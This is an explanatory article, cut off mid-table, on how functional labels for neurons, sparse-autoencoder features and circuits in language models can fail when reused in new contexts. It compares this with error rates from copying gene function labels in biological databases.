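# Reusing functional labels for neurons, features and circuits in new contexts, and how the errors spread

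## What a functional label says, and what reusing it assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers in the field divide a network into parts, propose a function for each part, and test the proposal. The usual product is a functional label: a short statement of what a part responds to or does, such as "plural nouns" or "copies names". Other people then rely on the label without redoing the work behind it. Someone finds a "deception" feature in a public directory and watches it for signs of lying, or explains a new result by way of "name-mover heads" that another group described years earlier. This is label reuse, which means relying on a label in a context other than the one that supplied its evidence. (Biologists have long done the same with genes, copying function labels from one sequence to a similar one.)

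### The parts that get labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Its layers update these numbers one after another, and the values at any point are called activations. A component is any part of this process that someone has labelled.

The smallest component is the neuron, a single unit that outputs one number per token. An earlier study had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, as possibly "monosemantic" (responding to one kind of thing). In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) clustered the texts that activate this neuron and had a language model describe each cluster separately. One description was about quantities and time periods, and another was about indefinite articles.

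An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Three heads in the late layers, which the paper calls name mover heads, attend to that name and copy it to the output. They belong to a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. This circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including heads that detect the repeated name and heads that keep the name movers from attending to that name.

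Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are common in language models. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with very small networks, one of which had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each property was rare, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 31% of its neighbour's value (the cosine of 72 degrees). This interference does little harm because rare properties seldom occur together and a nonlinear step filters out small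 amounts of it. But each of the two dimensions now responds to several properties. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, when the directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a second network, which rewrites the model's activations x as a sum:

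x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current token. Training pushes most strengths to zero. The directions form a dictionary, and each entry is called a feature. Researchers also use "feature" for the property of the text that an entry supposedly tracks, which makes it easy to assume the two match. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. One entry responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

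### How researchers make a label

Researchers start labelling a component by running a large body of text through the model, recording how strongly the component activates on each token, and keeping the excerpts with the highest values. Some also sample excerpts with lower activations. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took up to ten top excerpts and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. The excerpts show what activates the component in that body of text, but not in other kinds of text. A neuron in the language model BERT looked like a detector of song titles on one dataset and of other things elsewhere. A more basic difficulty is that top-activating texts often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

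Next, a person or a language model reads the excerpts and writes down what they have in common. This is called auto-interpretation when a language model does it, and the description is typically 10 or 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The description names a theme that a reader can see, but several themes may fit the same excerpts. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a feature of the open model Llama 3.1 that had been automatically labeled "references to coffee". The feature responds to the letters "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". A reader who sees only excerpts about coffee cannot tell which description is right.

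The description is then scored on text that the labeller has not seen. Three formats are common. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the component's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection, the model reads an excerpt and judges whether anything in it fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the label. Detection takes far fewer resources than simulation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates a reduction of about 150-fold for Delphi, a system built around detection.

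If the test is sound, a good score shows that the label predicts activation on more text of the same sort. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that some tests are not sound. In stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features and their labels, the software put an average of 3.6 marks on excerpts where the feature was inactive and 1.9 on excerpts where it was active. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number on the inactive excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive excerpts) of 0.969. Language models that read the label reached 0.838. The labels are still informative. On excerpts cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the real label, and 0.013 when it had a shuffled one. Chen also did not find that published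 rankings of features were wrong. The problem is the level of the scores, because a score of 0.84 may seem to reflect the label's quality even though the test can be passed without using the label.

The choice of negative examples also matters. A random inactive excerpt is usually about something else, so even a vague label is enough to tell it from an active one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore added harder negatives, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. It also took the excerpts for scoring from different articles than those used for labelling.

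Even a sound score can conflate specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active, with sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Sensitivity is the more important of the two when a feature is used as an alarm. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked features, and found that strong activations fitted the labels well and weak ones less so. They found sensitivity much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. One way to test it is to write new text from the label and check whether the feature activates, which *SAGE* (2025) calls generative accuracy.

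Nothing described so far changes the model's computation, but some researchers go on to intervene in it. Ablation removes a component's output, often by replacing it with an average value. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one recorded in another run, such as one on the same sentence with different names. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, and the rest of the model then runs on the changed activations.

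Templeton and colleagues tested both what activates a "code error" feature and what the feature does. It fired on a misspelt variable in a Python program and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which ruled out the label "typos in code". These tests showed what activates the feature, but not what it does. The researchers then forced the feature to a high value on a correct program, and the model produced an error message that no real run would have given. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output that the program would have had without the bug. They did not claim that the feature covers every error in code, and suspected that there are many others like it.

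Wang and colleagues labeled the name mover heads in the opposite order. They first patched each head's direct path to the output and kept the heads whose replacement made the model's answer worse. They then looked at what those heads attend to, and finally checked whether they copy names. For over 95% of the names they tried, the input name was among the head's top five output tokens, compared with under 20% for an average head.

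An intervention shows that changing a component changes the output on the prompts tested, but not that it is the only component that could do the job. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do not copy the name began to do so. The label "backup name mover" therefore describes what these heads do only after the ablation. For circuits, the analyst's choices can also determine the conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reran the analysis of a single model on a single task under many defensible settings. The analysis attributed the behaviour to early layers in 41.1% of the settings, the most common conclusion, and to late layers in 28.5%, the second most common.

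### Three claims in one label

A reader could take the label "deception" to mean that text about deception activates the feature, that the feature's value shows whether deception is going on, or that the feature makes the model deceive. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A feature that activates on a property may carry little information about it. If a feature fires on every lie but also on most fiction, its firing is poor evidence of a lie. The gap between information and effect is wider. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that a successful probe shows only that the property can be decoded at that point. Later layers may never use it. Steering does demonstrate an effect, but a direction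 that reliably makes a model refuse requests may still not be what the model itself uses when it refuses.

Ordinary verbs obscure these differences. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. The study was a pilot, and they attributed the result to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings. The cause hardly matters for label reuse, because later users see the verb ("encodes", "mediates") but rarely the experiment.

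### Reuse as an argument

A context is the set of conditions under which someone observes a component, and a label can leave its original context in at least five ways:

- The dataset can change, from web pages to medical notes, say.
- The language or script can change.
- The task can change. Wang and colleagues found their heads with 15 sentence templates, all for one task.
- The strength of an intervention can change. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value. Ronge and colleagues found that the useful strength varies from feature to feature, and that steering in early layers tends to produce chaos while steering in late layers does little.
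- The model version can change, through further training or outright replacement. Ronge and colleagues, who had no access to Claude's internals, tested Anthropic's claims on Llama and had to assume that similar features recur across models.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) observes that researchers often validate interpretation methods on a handful of very specific examples, and calls for tests across dozens of datasets and tasks before anyone trusts a method in deployment. When a method has been validated on only a few examples, the labels made with it also start with narrow evidence.

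Here is an invented case. A researcher trains an SAE on a language model and finds a feature whose top texts are customer-service emails saying sorry. Auto-interpretation yields the label "apologies". The label scores well on further emails, and subtracting the feature's direction makes the model draft replies that no longer apologise. A second team runs a chat assistant, which a company made by training the same model further. The assistant apologises too much, in English and in Spanish. The team looks up "apologies" in a directory, planning to count the assistant's apologies with the feature and then to reduce them by subtracting it. Their plan rests on four assumptions:

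1. The label was right at first.
2. It belongs to the same component that the team is now using.
3. The component responds to the same things in the new context.
4. The component has the same effects there.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose the apology label was wrong from the start. The feature actually responds to the courteous style of replies to complaints. Nearly every such email contains an apology, so testing on more emails of that kind could not expose the mistake. Subtracting the feature removed that whole style, including the apologies. The team is using the same feature in chat, where it behaves exactly as it did in email, and it still does not respond to "sorry, I forgot your birthday". Testing it on a courteous email with no apology would have exposed the mistake at the outset.

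Now suppose the original label is right, but the team has trained a new SAE on the assistant and picked the feature labelled "apologies". In the new dictionary, that feature covers admissions of legal fault. The original feature would have worked, but the team isn't using it. A shared label is weak evidence that two features are the same. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined one annotated collection in which 722 features had only 235 distinct labels.

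Or the team has the right feature, but it fires on "I'm sorry" and hardly at all on "lo siento". Subtracting its direction still removes apologies in both languages, but a count based on when it fires misses most of the Spanish ones.

In the last variant, the count is accurate in both languages, but the subtraction has no effect. Further training has given the assistant a second way to produce the same words, similar to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The original steering experiment was sound for the model the researcher tested.

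How much a failed assumption matters depends on the use. A team that only wants to count apologies can ignore the fourth assumption, and one that only wants to suppress them by subtracting a fixed amount on every token doesn't need the third. Most labels come with no record of which assumptions anyone has checked.

### Three kinds of error

A label can be wrong from the start. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature automatically labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that fires just as readily on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a sunset shot. They leave open whether the label missed the feature's meaning or the feature itself combines several concepts. Either way, the label misdescribes the feature in ordinary English text, and a wider sample of such text is enough to reveal the error.

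A label can also be accurate for a certain range of inputs but be used outside it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied features whose labels describe content and that fire on both a sentence in English and a reworded version in Russian. At layer 53 of the model Gemma-3-27B, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of rewordings in English and on 30.1% of the same sentences in Serbian. When Karne checked a sample of the features that had failed to fire, their labels were mostly accurate for their top-activating texts. So repeating the original test would not uncover this kind of error.

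Error propagation is the spread of a wrong label into further labels or conclusions that rely on it. It requires a second piece of work, and the original label may have been wrong from the start or applied too broadly later. If the team with the chat assistant publishes a finding that Spanish speakers receive fewer apologies, and a third group builds on that, a later correction to the "apologies" entry will change neither paper. Labels are easily separated from their evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from GPT-5 that lists the published labels of the heads in the name-copying circuit, including layer and head numbers, but credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues did the work at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. The mistake is harmless in itself, but a reader who wanted to check how those heads got their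 names would look in the wrong place first.

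## How gene databases came to hold wrong function labels

Biologists have copied function labels from gene to gene for about 30 years, and several groups have counted the mistakes. Their counts give a rough idea of how often reused labels are wrong and which kinds of error are most common.

### Copying a label from a similar sequence

Most of the genes in these databases carry instructions for a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a working shape. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. Sequencing a gene is quick and cheap, but finding out what its protein does takes laboratory work on that one protein, so sequences have piled up much faster than experiments. The protein database UniProt held nearly 185 million entries when Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) wrote *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers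 misannotation*, and curators had reviewed only 0.3% of them. Even in the well-studied model plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, only about 44% of genes have a function label based on an experiment, according to figures in *Non‐homology‐based prediction of gene functions in maize (Zea mays ssp. mays)* by Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020).

Most other genes get their labels by annotation transfer. In the simplest method, a program such as BLAST searches a database for sequences similar to a new sequence. If the best match is close enough, the new sequence receives that match's label. A more careful method uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical profile of a whole group of proteins, to score how well the new sequence fits the group.

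Both methods are based on the tendency of proteins with a common ancestor to keep its structure and often its function. They work often enough to be very useful. In *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber (2010) describe a search on an uncharacterised yeast gene, Eco1, that matched a known group of proteins. The match suggested a function, which experiments confirmed. Label reuse in neural networks has a comparable justification only in some cases. When a company trains an existing model further, the new version inherits the original's components, but two models trained separately have no common ancestor.

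### Why similar proteins can do different things

New functions often arise through gene duplication. One copy of the gene can keep the original function while mutations adapt the other to a new one. The two proteins remain very similar, and a difference of a few amino acids can be enough to change which molecule an enzyme acts on, as de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*. In *Why study moonlighting proteins?*, Jeffery (2015) describes two proteins in the lens of the duck's eye that share 89% of their amino acid sequence, though only one of them has enzyme activity.

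Over a long time, repeated gene duplication produces a superfamily, a large group of related proteins that share some structural or chemical feature. A superfamily of enzymes can contain many families, each catalysing its own reaction. The enolase superfamily, for example, includes the mandelate racemase and fuconate dehydratase families. One bacterial sequence in the GenBank NR database was labelled "mandelate racemase" but did not fit that family's profile. It fitted the fuconate dehydratase profile well and had all the amino acids needed for that reaction. Eleven other sequences in the database were extremely similar to it and had the same label, so the error had probably spread by copying.

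Sequences can also look alike without sharing an ancestor. Proteins that sit in a cell membrane need long water-repelling stretches, and many secreted proteins begin with a short water-repelling tag called a signal peptide. These stretches resemble one another because of physical constraints. When Wong and colleagues searched for the function of a fungal protein called Alt a 1, they found an apparently significant match to a group of bacterial proteins that had only the signal peptide in common with it. They estimated that at least 2.1% to 13.6% of the matches between one large protein database and a set of checked profiles were unjustified for such reasons.

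### Counting errors in 37 enzyme families

The mandelate racemase case comes from *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009). As a standard for judging labels, the team chose 37 well-studied enzyme families from six superfamilies. In nearly every family, the three-dimensional structure of at least one member was known. The team then collected 7,255 sequences whose labels named one of the 37 functions. The sequences came from four databases: GenBank NR and TrEMBL, where software assigns most of the labels; KEGG, which organises proteins by metabolic pathway; and Swiss-Prot, where curators review each entry by hand.

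Each sequence went through four checks, and a single failure counted as a wrong label:

1. Does the sequence fit the profile of the right superfamily?
2. Does it fit the profile of the specific family in its label?
3. Does it have the amino acids that the reaction requires? One sequence fitted its family's profile but had a histidine where the reaction needs a lysine.
4. Does it fit the family's profile well enough? The threshold was the score of the lowest-scoring true member. A supposed galactonate dehydratase scored 126.6 where the threshold was 843.6.

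In the three databases without systematic hand curation, the average error rate ranged from about 5% to 63% across superfamilies. Rates for single families varied even more. In GenBank NR, none of the "fuconate dehydratase" labels were wrong, but 90% of the "mandelate racemase" labels were. Ten of the 37 families had an error rate above 80% in at least one database. Swiss-Prot's error rate was close to 0% for most families but high for a few. The researchers found no correlation between a family's error rate and properties such as its size or the diversity of its sequences.

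The share of wrong labels also rose over time. Almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 had wrong labels, but by 2005 about 40% did. More data alone would have raised the number of errors but not their share. Schnoes and colleagues suspect that copying from earlier wrong entries was a major cause of the rise.

In GenBank NR, 85% of the errors were what the paper calls overprediction, meaning the label was more specific than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, a sequence clearly belongs to the enolase superfamily but has the label of one particular family within it. "Member of the enolase superfamily" would have been correct, though less useful. The count left out another kind of overstatement, in which entries were labeled "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme". This suggests an enzyme that carries out both reactions, but no such enzyme exists in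 the superfamily. The phrase is the name of a profile that covers many different functions, and someone had copied it without giving its source.

Few of the errors were fixed. When the team rechecked a random sample of 111 wrongly labelled sequences in GenBank NR, 96% still had the same label, three had a correct one, and one no longer had a function label. Part of the reason is that GenBank NR is an archive, where each label belongs to whoever submitted the sequence and the database's staff usually cannot change it. Labels can be corrected where someone is responsible for them. *Exploring inconsistencies in genome-wide protein function annotations* (Andorf, Dobbs and Honavar, 2007) used machine learning to find errors in a set of gene labels, and the original annotators replied that they had since corrected the errors.

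Most of the judgments behind these error rates rest on computed profiles rather than new experiments, but two checks support them. Among 1,155 sequences whose labels were judged wrong in GenBank NR and Swiss-Prot, published experiments contradicted the judgment for only six. Other laboratories later tested 27 of the sequences, and 26 of the judgments were right. Looser thresholds lowered the error rates somewhat, but most of the labels judged wrong were still judged wrong. The team ignored words such as "putative" and "probable", so a label offered as a guess counted as a plain statement, which raised the error count. The rates also depend on the choice of families, since superfamilies with many different reactions are unusually hard to label. Schnoes and colleagues say that their rates do not apply to the databases as a whole.

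### Testing one label in the laboratory

Rembeza and Engqvist used direct experiments to study one enzyme function, S-2-hydroxyacid oxidase. They found 1,058 different sequences with that label in the enzyme database BRENDA. Experimental evidence or expert review supported only 17 of them. Fourteen of the 17 came from animals, plants and other eukaryotes, while over 90% of all the sequences came from bacteria. Nearly four in five sequences shared less than a quarter of their amino acids with the closest of the 17.

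The researchers made 122 of the proteins in bacteria, and 65 dissolved well enough to test. Of these, 24 had the structural unit found in all known enzymes of this kind, and 14 of the 24 showed the expected activity. The other 41 lacked that unit and were inactive, had no consistent pattern of activity, or did something else. Six, for instance, acted on only one of the six substances tested and probably belong to a different class of enzyme. Since 78% of all sequences with the label lack the unit, the researchers concluded that at least 78% of the labels are wrong.

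This is an inference from a sample, and some inactive proteins may have folded badly in the laboratory. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* later provided some support for it. Its prediction model did not give the expected label to 86% of the 2017 sequences in the same class, or to 90% of those in a 2019 version of the database. Across all of BRENDA, Rembeza and Engqvist found that nearly 18% of sequences resemble no tested member of their class. Some of those labels may still be correct, because unrelated enzymes can carry out the same reaction, but the sequences lack the similarity to tested members that annotation transfer depends on.

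### Two verdicts on the Gene Ontology

Enzymes have unusually precise functions. The standard vocabulary for describing the functions of genes in general is the Gene Ontology (GO), a set of terms arranged from general to specific. Each GO label has a code for the type of evidence behind it, so researchers can compare labels based on different kinds of evidence.

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, did this for labels that human curators had assigned. They had no set of known answers, so they estimated the error rate indirectly. For each of about 59,000 sequences, they searched for similar sequences and calculated the precision of each match, meaning the share of the similar sequence's GO terms that the first sequence also had. They kept the best match for each. Then they replaced some of the terms with deliberate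 errors, at rates from 2% to 40%, and saw precision fall in a nearly straight line. If one knows what precision would be with no errors at all, one can follow the line backwards to find how many errors were there at the start:

E = (M − B) / s

The original error rate is estimated by subtracting the precision before anyone added errors from the precision expected without errors, then dividing by the rate at which precision falls as errors are added. For labels that curators had based on sequence similarity, the calculation is (0.442 − 0.305) / 0.282, which gives 49%. For labels based on other evidence the estimate was 13% to 18%, and for all curated labels together it was 28% to 30%.

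M is the weak point, because nobody can observe a database without errors. The researchers estimated it both as the share of best matches with at least one term in common and as the precision among sequences from UniProt's curators, whose labels they assumed to be perfect. The two methods agreed closely for similarity-based labels, but both rest on rough assumptions, and a change of 0.02 in M would move the 49% by about seven percentage points. The estimate also changed with how similar two sequences had to be to count as a match. The 49% is therefore a rough figure, but the gap between it and 13–18% is large enough to suggest that similarity-based labels really were worse.

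A natural conclusion would be that labels from software, with no curator involved, must be worse still. Many users did leave such labels out of their analyses. Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, tested that belief by comparing an old release of a GO database, from January 2008, with one from January 2011. In the meantime curators had added new experimental results, some of which confirmed or contradicted labels that software had assigned earlier. The researchers defined reliability as

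reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + rejected + removed)

and calculated it for each GO term. The average was 0.52 for software labels and 0.33 for labels that curators had assigned without direct experimental evidence. Much of the second figure came from one batch of mouse labels, which the database removed after doubts arose about the papers behind them. Without that type of evidence, the curators' figure rose to 0.58, close to that of the software. Reliability had also improved from release to release.

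The reliability of 0.52 was calculated only from labels that had been confirmed, rejected or removed, so it does not mean that 48% of all the labels were wrong. Scientists record far more positive findings than negative ones, which biases reliability upward. Counting every removal as a rejection, even when the database had only adopted a more cautious policy, biases it downward. The data also came from 12 heavily studied species, so they give little information about the many species that have only software labels.

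| Study | Labels examined | What the number means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnoes and colleagues | Labels for 37 enzyme functions | Share that failed a check against well-studied families | About 5% to 63% by superfamily, outside Swiss-Prot |
| Jones and colleagues | GO labels assigned by curators | Error rate estimated from the effect of added errors | 49% if based on similarity, 13% to 18% otherwise |
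| Škunca and colleagues | GO labels assigned by software | Share confirmed, among labels later confirmed, rejected or removed | 0.52 |

The three results are compatible. Most of the software labels that Škunca and colleagues studied came from keywords and profiles that curators had prepared, so the study did not show that copying from the nearest match is safe. They accept that cruder methods may have deserved their bad reputation. Their study is better evidence that a person's approval does not guarantee a correct label. The 49% estimate supports the same conclusion, since curators had approved all of those labels.

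### Predictions from machine learning

Newer methods learn the link between sequence and function from millions of examples. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepECtransformer, a neural network trained on 22 million enzyme sequences from TrEMBL. It predicts an enzyme's EC number, a four-part code in which each part narrows down the reaction. On about two million held-out sequences, 97% of its predictions agreed with the recorded label. It also exposed some errors in the database. One algal protein was labelled "lactate dehydrogenase", but the network predicted malate dehydrogenase, and a laboratory test confirmed the prediction.

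The team then predicted EC numbers for 464 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* whose function was not established. They tested three in the laboratory, and all three showed the predicted activity.

One of the three was a protein called YciO. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) recounts that Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist, had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and knew that the prediction was wrong. The network had predicted that YciO had the same function as TsaC, a related protein that helps to chemically modify transfer RNA. But *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it has plenty of YciO. The laboratory test had detected a real reaction, but it was about 20,000 times slower than TsaC's. YciO probably descends from a duplicate of the TsaC gene and may have kept some of the original activity.

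This led de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues to check 453 of the predictions by hand against databases and published experiments. They judged 245 (54%) inconsistent with the evidence and 42 uncertain. The remaining 166 were correct, but 136 of these were already in UniProt, 27 were less precise than the existing entry, and only three were new to the database.

Specific evidence contradicted the network's predictions for 119 proteins. The network labelled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. In other cases, biologists already knew that a different protein did the job, and bacteria without that protein could not do it. The other 126 errors were implausible repetitions. For example, the network labelled twelve proteins "histidine kinase", although none of them resembles a histidine kinase and experiments have confirmed a different function for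 eight. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a sequence contains nothing the network can use, the network tends to output labels that were common in training. When they analysed which amino acids had influenced each prediction, they found that a few positions stood out in the correct predictions and almost none in the wrong ones.

The 54% is not the network's general error rate, because other methods had already failed on these proteins. The contrast with the 97% still matters because the held-out sequences resembled the training data and were scored against labels from the same kind of source, while the unknown proteins were a new context.

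### Correct labels that leave something out

Some proteins, which biologists call moonlighting proteins, perform the function on their label and also an unrelated one. To qualify, a single protein chain must perform two or more distinct functions. The term excludes proteins that perform one function in two places and families whose members do different things. Jeffery reports that a database of confirmed cases had more than 270 entries by 2015, and thinks that many more remain undiscovered. Researchers usually find these proteins by chance, according to *Moonlighting Proteins*, a 2025 paper on their structure.

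Some proteins do different things depending on where they are, the type of cell, or which other substances are present. Phosphoglucose isomerase helps break down sugar inside the cell, but it also acts as a signal between cells and plays a part in the spread of breast cancer. A laboratory that tests only for the sugar reaction will keep confirming the protein's label without detecting its role as a signal.

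Moonlighting makes annotation transfer harder, because a protein similar to a moonlighting one may have both of its functions, one or neither. Mammalian cells have two versions of the enzyme aconitase, and both convert citrate to isocitrate. The version in the main body of the cell also binds to messenger RNA, while the one in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, helps to maintain the DNA there. It is therefore safe to copy the label "converts citrate to isocitrate" from one to the other, but not "binds messenger RNA".

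In *On knowing a gene*, Kwon, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that a gene's function normally depends on context, and that a fixed list of functions is the wrong way to record it. GO's terms for molecular functions leave out where and when the activity happens. They compare genes to words with several meanings. A dictionary can list "apple" as both a fruit and a computer company, but readers need the sentence to know which is meant. They warn against taking the comparison too far, since genes are not arranged in order as words are. They propose describing each gene by a set of probabilities over functions learned from data, with a table linking those functions to different cell states. This would require large experiments that switch off genes in many kinds of cell, and the proposal is still mostly a research programme.

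Existing databases contain signs of wrong labels. GO has a "NOT" marker for functions that a protein lacks. In the January 2011 release, Škunca and colleagues found 493 gene products that had the same term both with and without the marker. Both labels can be correct, because a protein may have a function in one tissue or at one stage of development and not in another. The files could not specify the tissue or stage, so the researchers left those pairs out of their analysis.

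## When a neuron or feature responds to different things in different text

The third assumption of label reuse is that a component responds to the same things in a new context as in the old one. Researchers can test this without intervening in the model, by running the same component on other text and looking at what activates it. They have found neurons whose apparent meaning changes with every corpus, and features that fire on the right words in three languages.

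### A BERT neuron with three meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents a sentence as 768 numbers in its last layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and looked for neurons with a clear meaning. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model. The questions with the highest values on neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton, so the obvious label was "song titles".

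Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, those that most strongly activated the same neuron in the unchanged model described historical events and began with a date. One was about a pilot in the Battle of Britain and another about a band's record contract. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the strongest activations were on sentences about someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

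To find out how common this was, the team added a fourth corpus, a broader sample of Wikipedia, and prepared sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for one of 25 randomly selected neurons. Others were the top ten for one of 33 random directions, which mix the 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions. Another 29 sets each contained ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set and noted any property the sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random.

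Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. However, the pattern depended on the corpus, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, with a pattern in 82% of their sets. A pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

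Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes:

- **Narrow corpora.** A simple classifier could tell from the 768 numbers which corpus a sentence came from. The corpora occupy separate regions of the space, so the sentences that lie furthest along a direction come from a different region each time.
- **Similar neighbours.** BERT's numbers for similar sentences are close together. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, and they share a topic for that reason, whatever the direction stands for.
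- **Annotator error.** People see patterns that may not be there. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

Some directions tracked the same thing in all four corpora, but far more were meaningful in only one kind of text. The team sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In any single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would produce practically none.

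### Labels that carry over

Some SAE features, by contrast, behave consistently in very different material. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text alone, yet the features also responded to images. Their feature for security vulnerabilities fired both on general discussion of vulnerabilities and on code that contained one. They call these observations very preliminary. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", that fired on the coffee words in an English paragraph and in its German and Japanese translations.

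Two other studies checked labels on a second body of text. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a Llama feature whose label, written from one dataset, concerned hallucination (a model's unsupported statements). The label also fit the texts that activated the feature most in a corpus of chat conversations, and activations predicted from the label correlated at 0.67 with the real ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) labeled many features using chat conversations, then used them, with those labels unchanged, to classify text in three datasets with different content. It measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. For the larger of two models, the scores were distributed similarly in all three datasets.

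This is good evidence that labels as a group do not become far less accurate outside their original corpus. It is weaker evidence about any particular label, because one label's score can fall while another's rises, leaving the distribution the same. The datasets also differ in subject, style and vocabulary, so we could not tell which of these caused a change in score.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

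Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences from a translation benchmark, in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts. Each sentence had a reworded version, which native speakers checked and corrected where necessary, and was paired with an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran them all through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and used published SAEs with 16,384 features per layer to record which features were active on the last token.

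The first question was how much the sets of active features overlap:

J = (features active on both texts) / (features active on at least one of them)

The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Averaged over all layers, it was 0.73 for a Serbian sentence written in both alphabets, 0.63 for an English sentence and its rewording, and 0.50 for a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation in the same alphabet. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, which share neither language, alphabet nor wording, still had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to something close to meaning.

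Karne then tested the Neuronpedia labels of the features that had fired on both the English original and the reworded Russian version. Karne discarded the one-third of the labels that described spelling, formatting or a particular language instead of content. If a label such as "diseases and conditions" is correct as written, the feature should also fire on every other version of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature did not fire.

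| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
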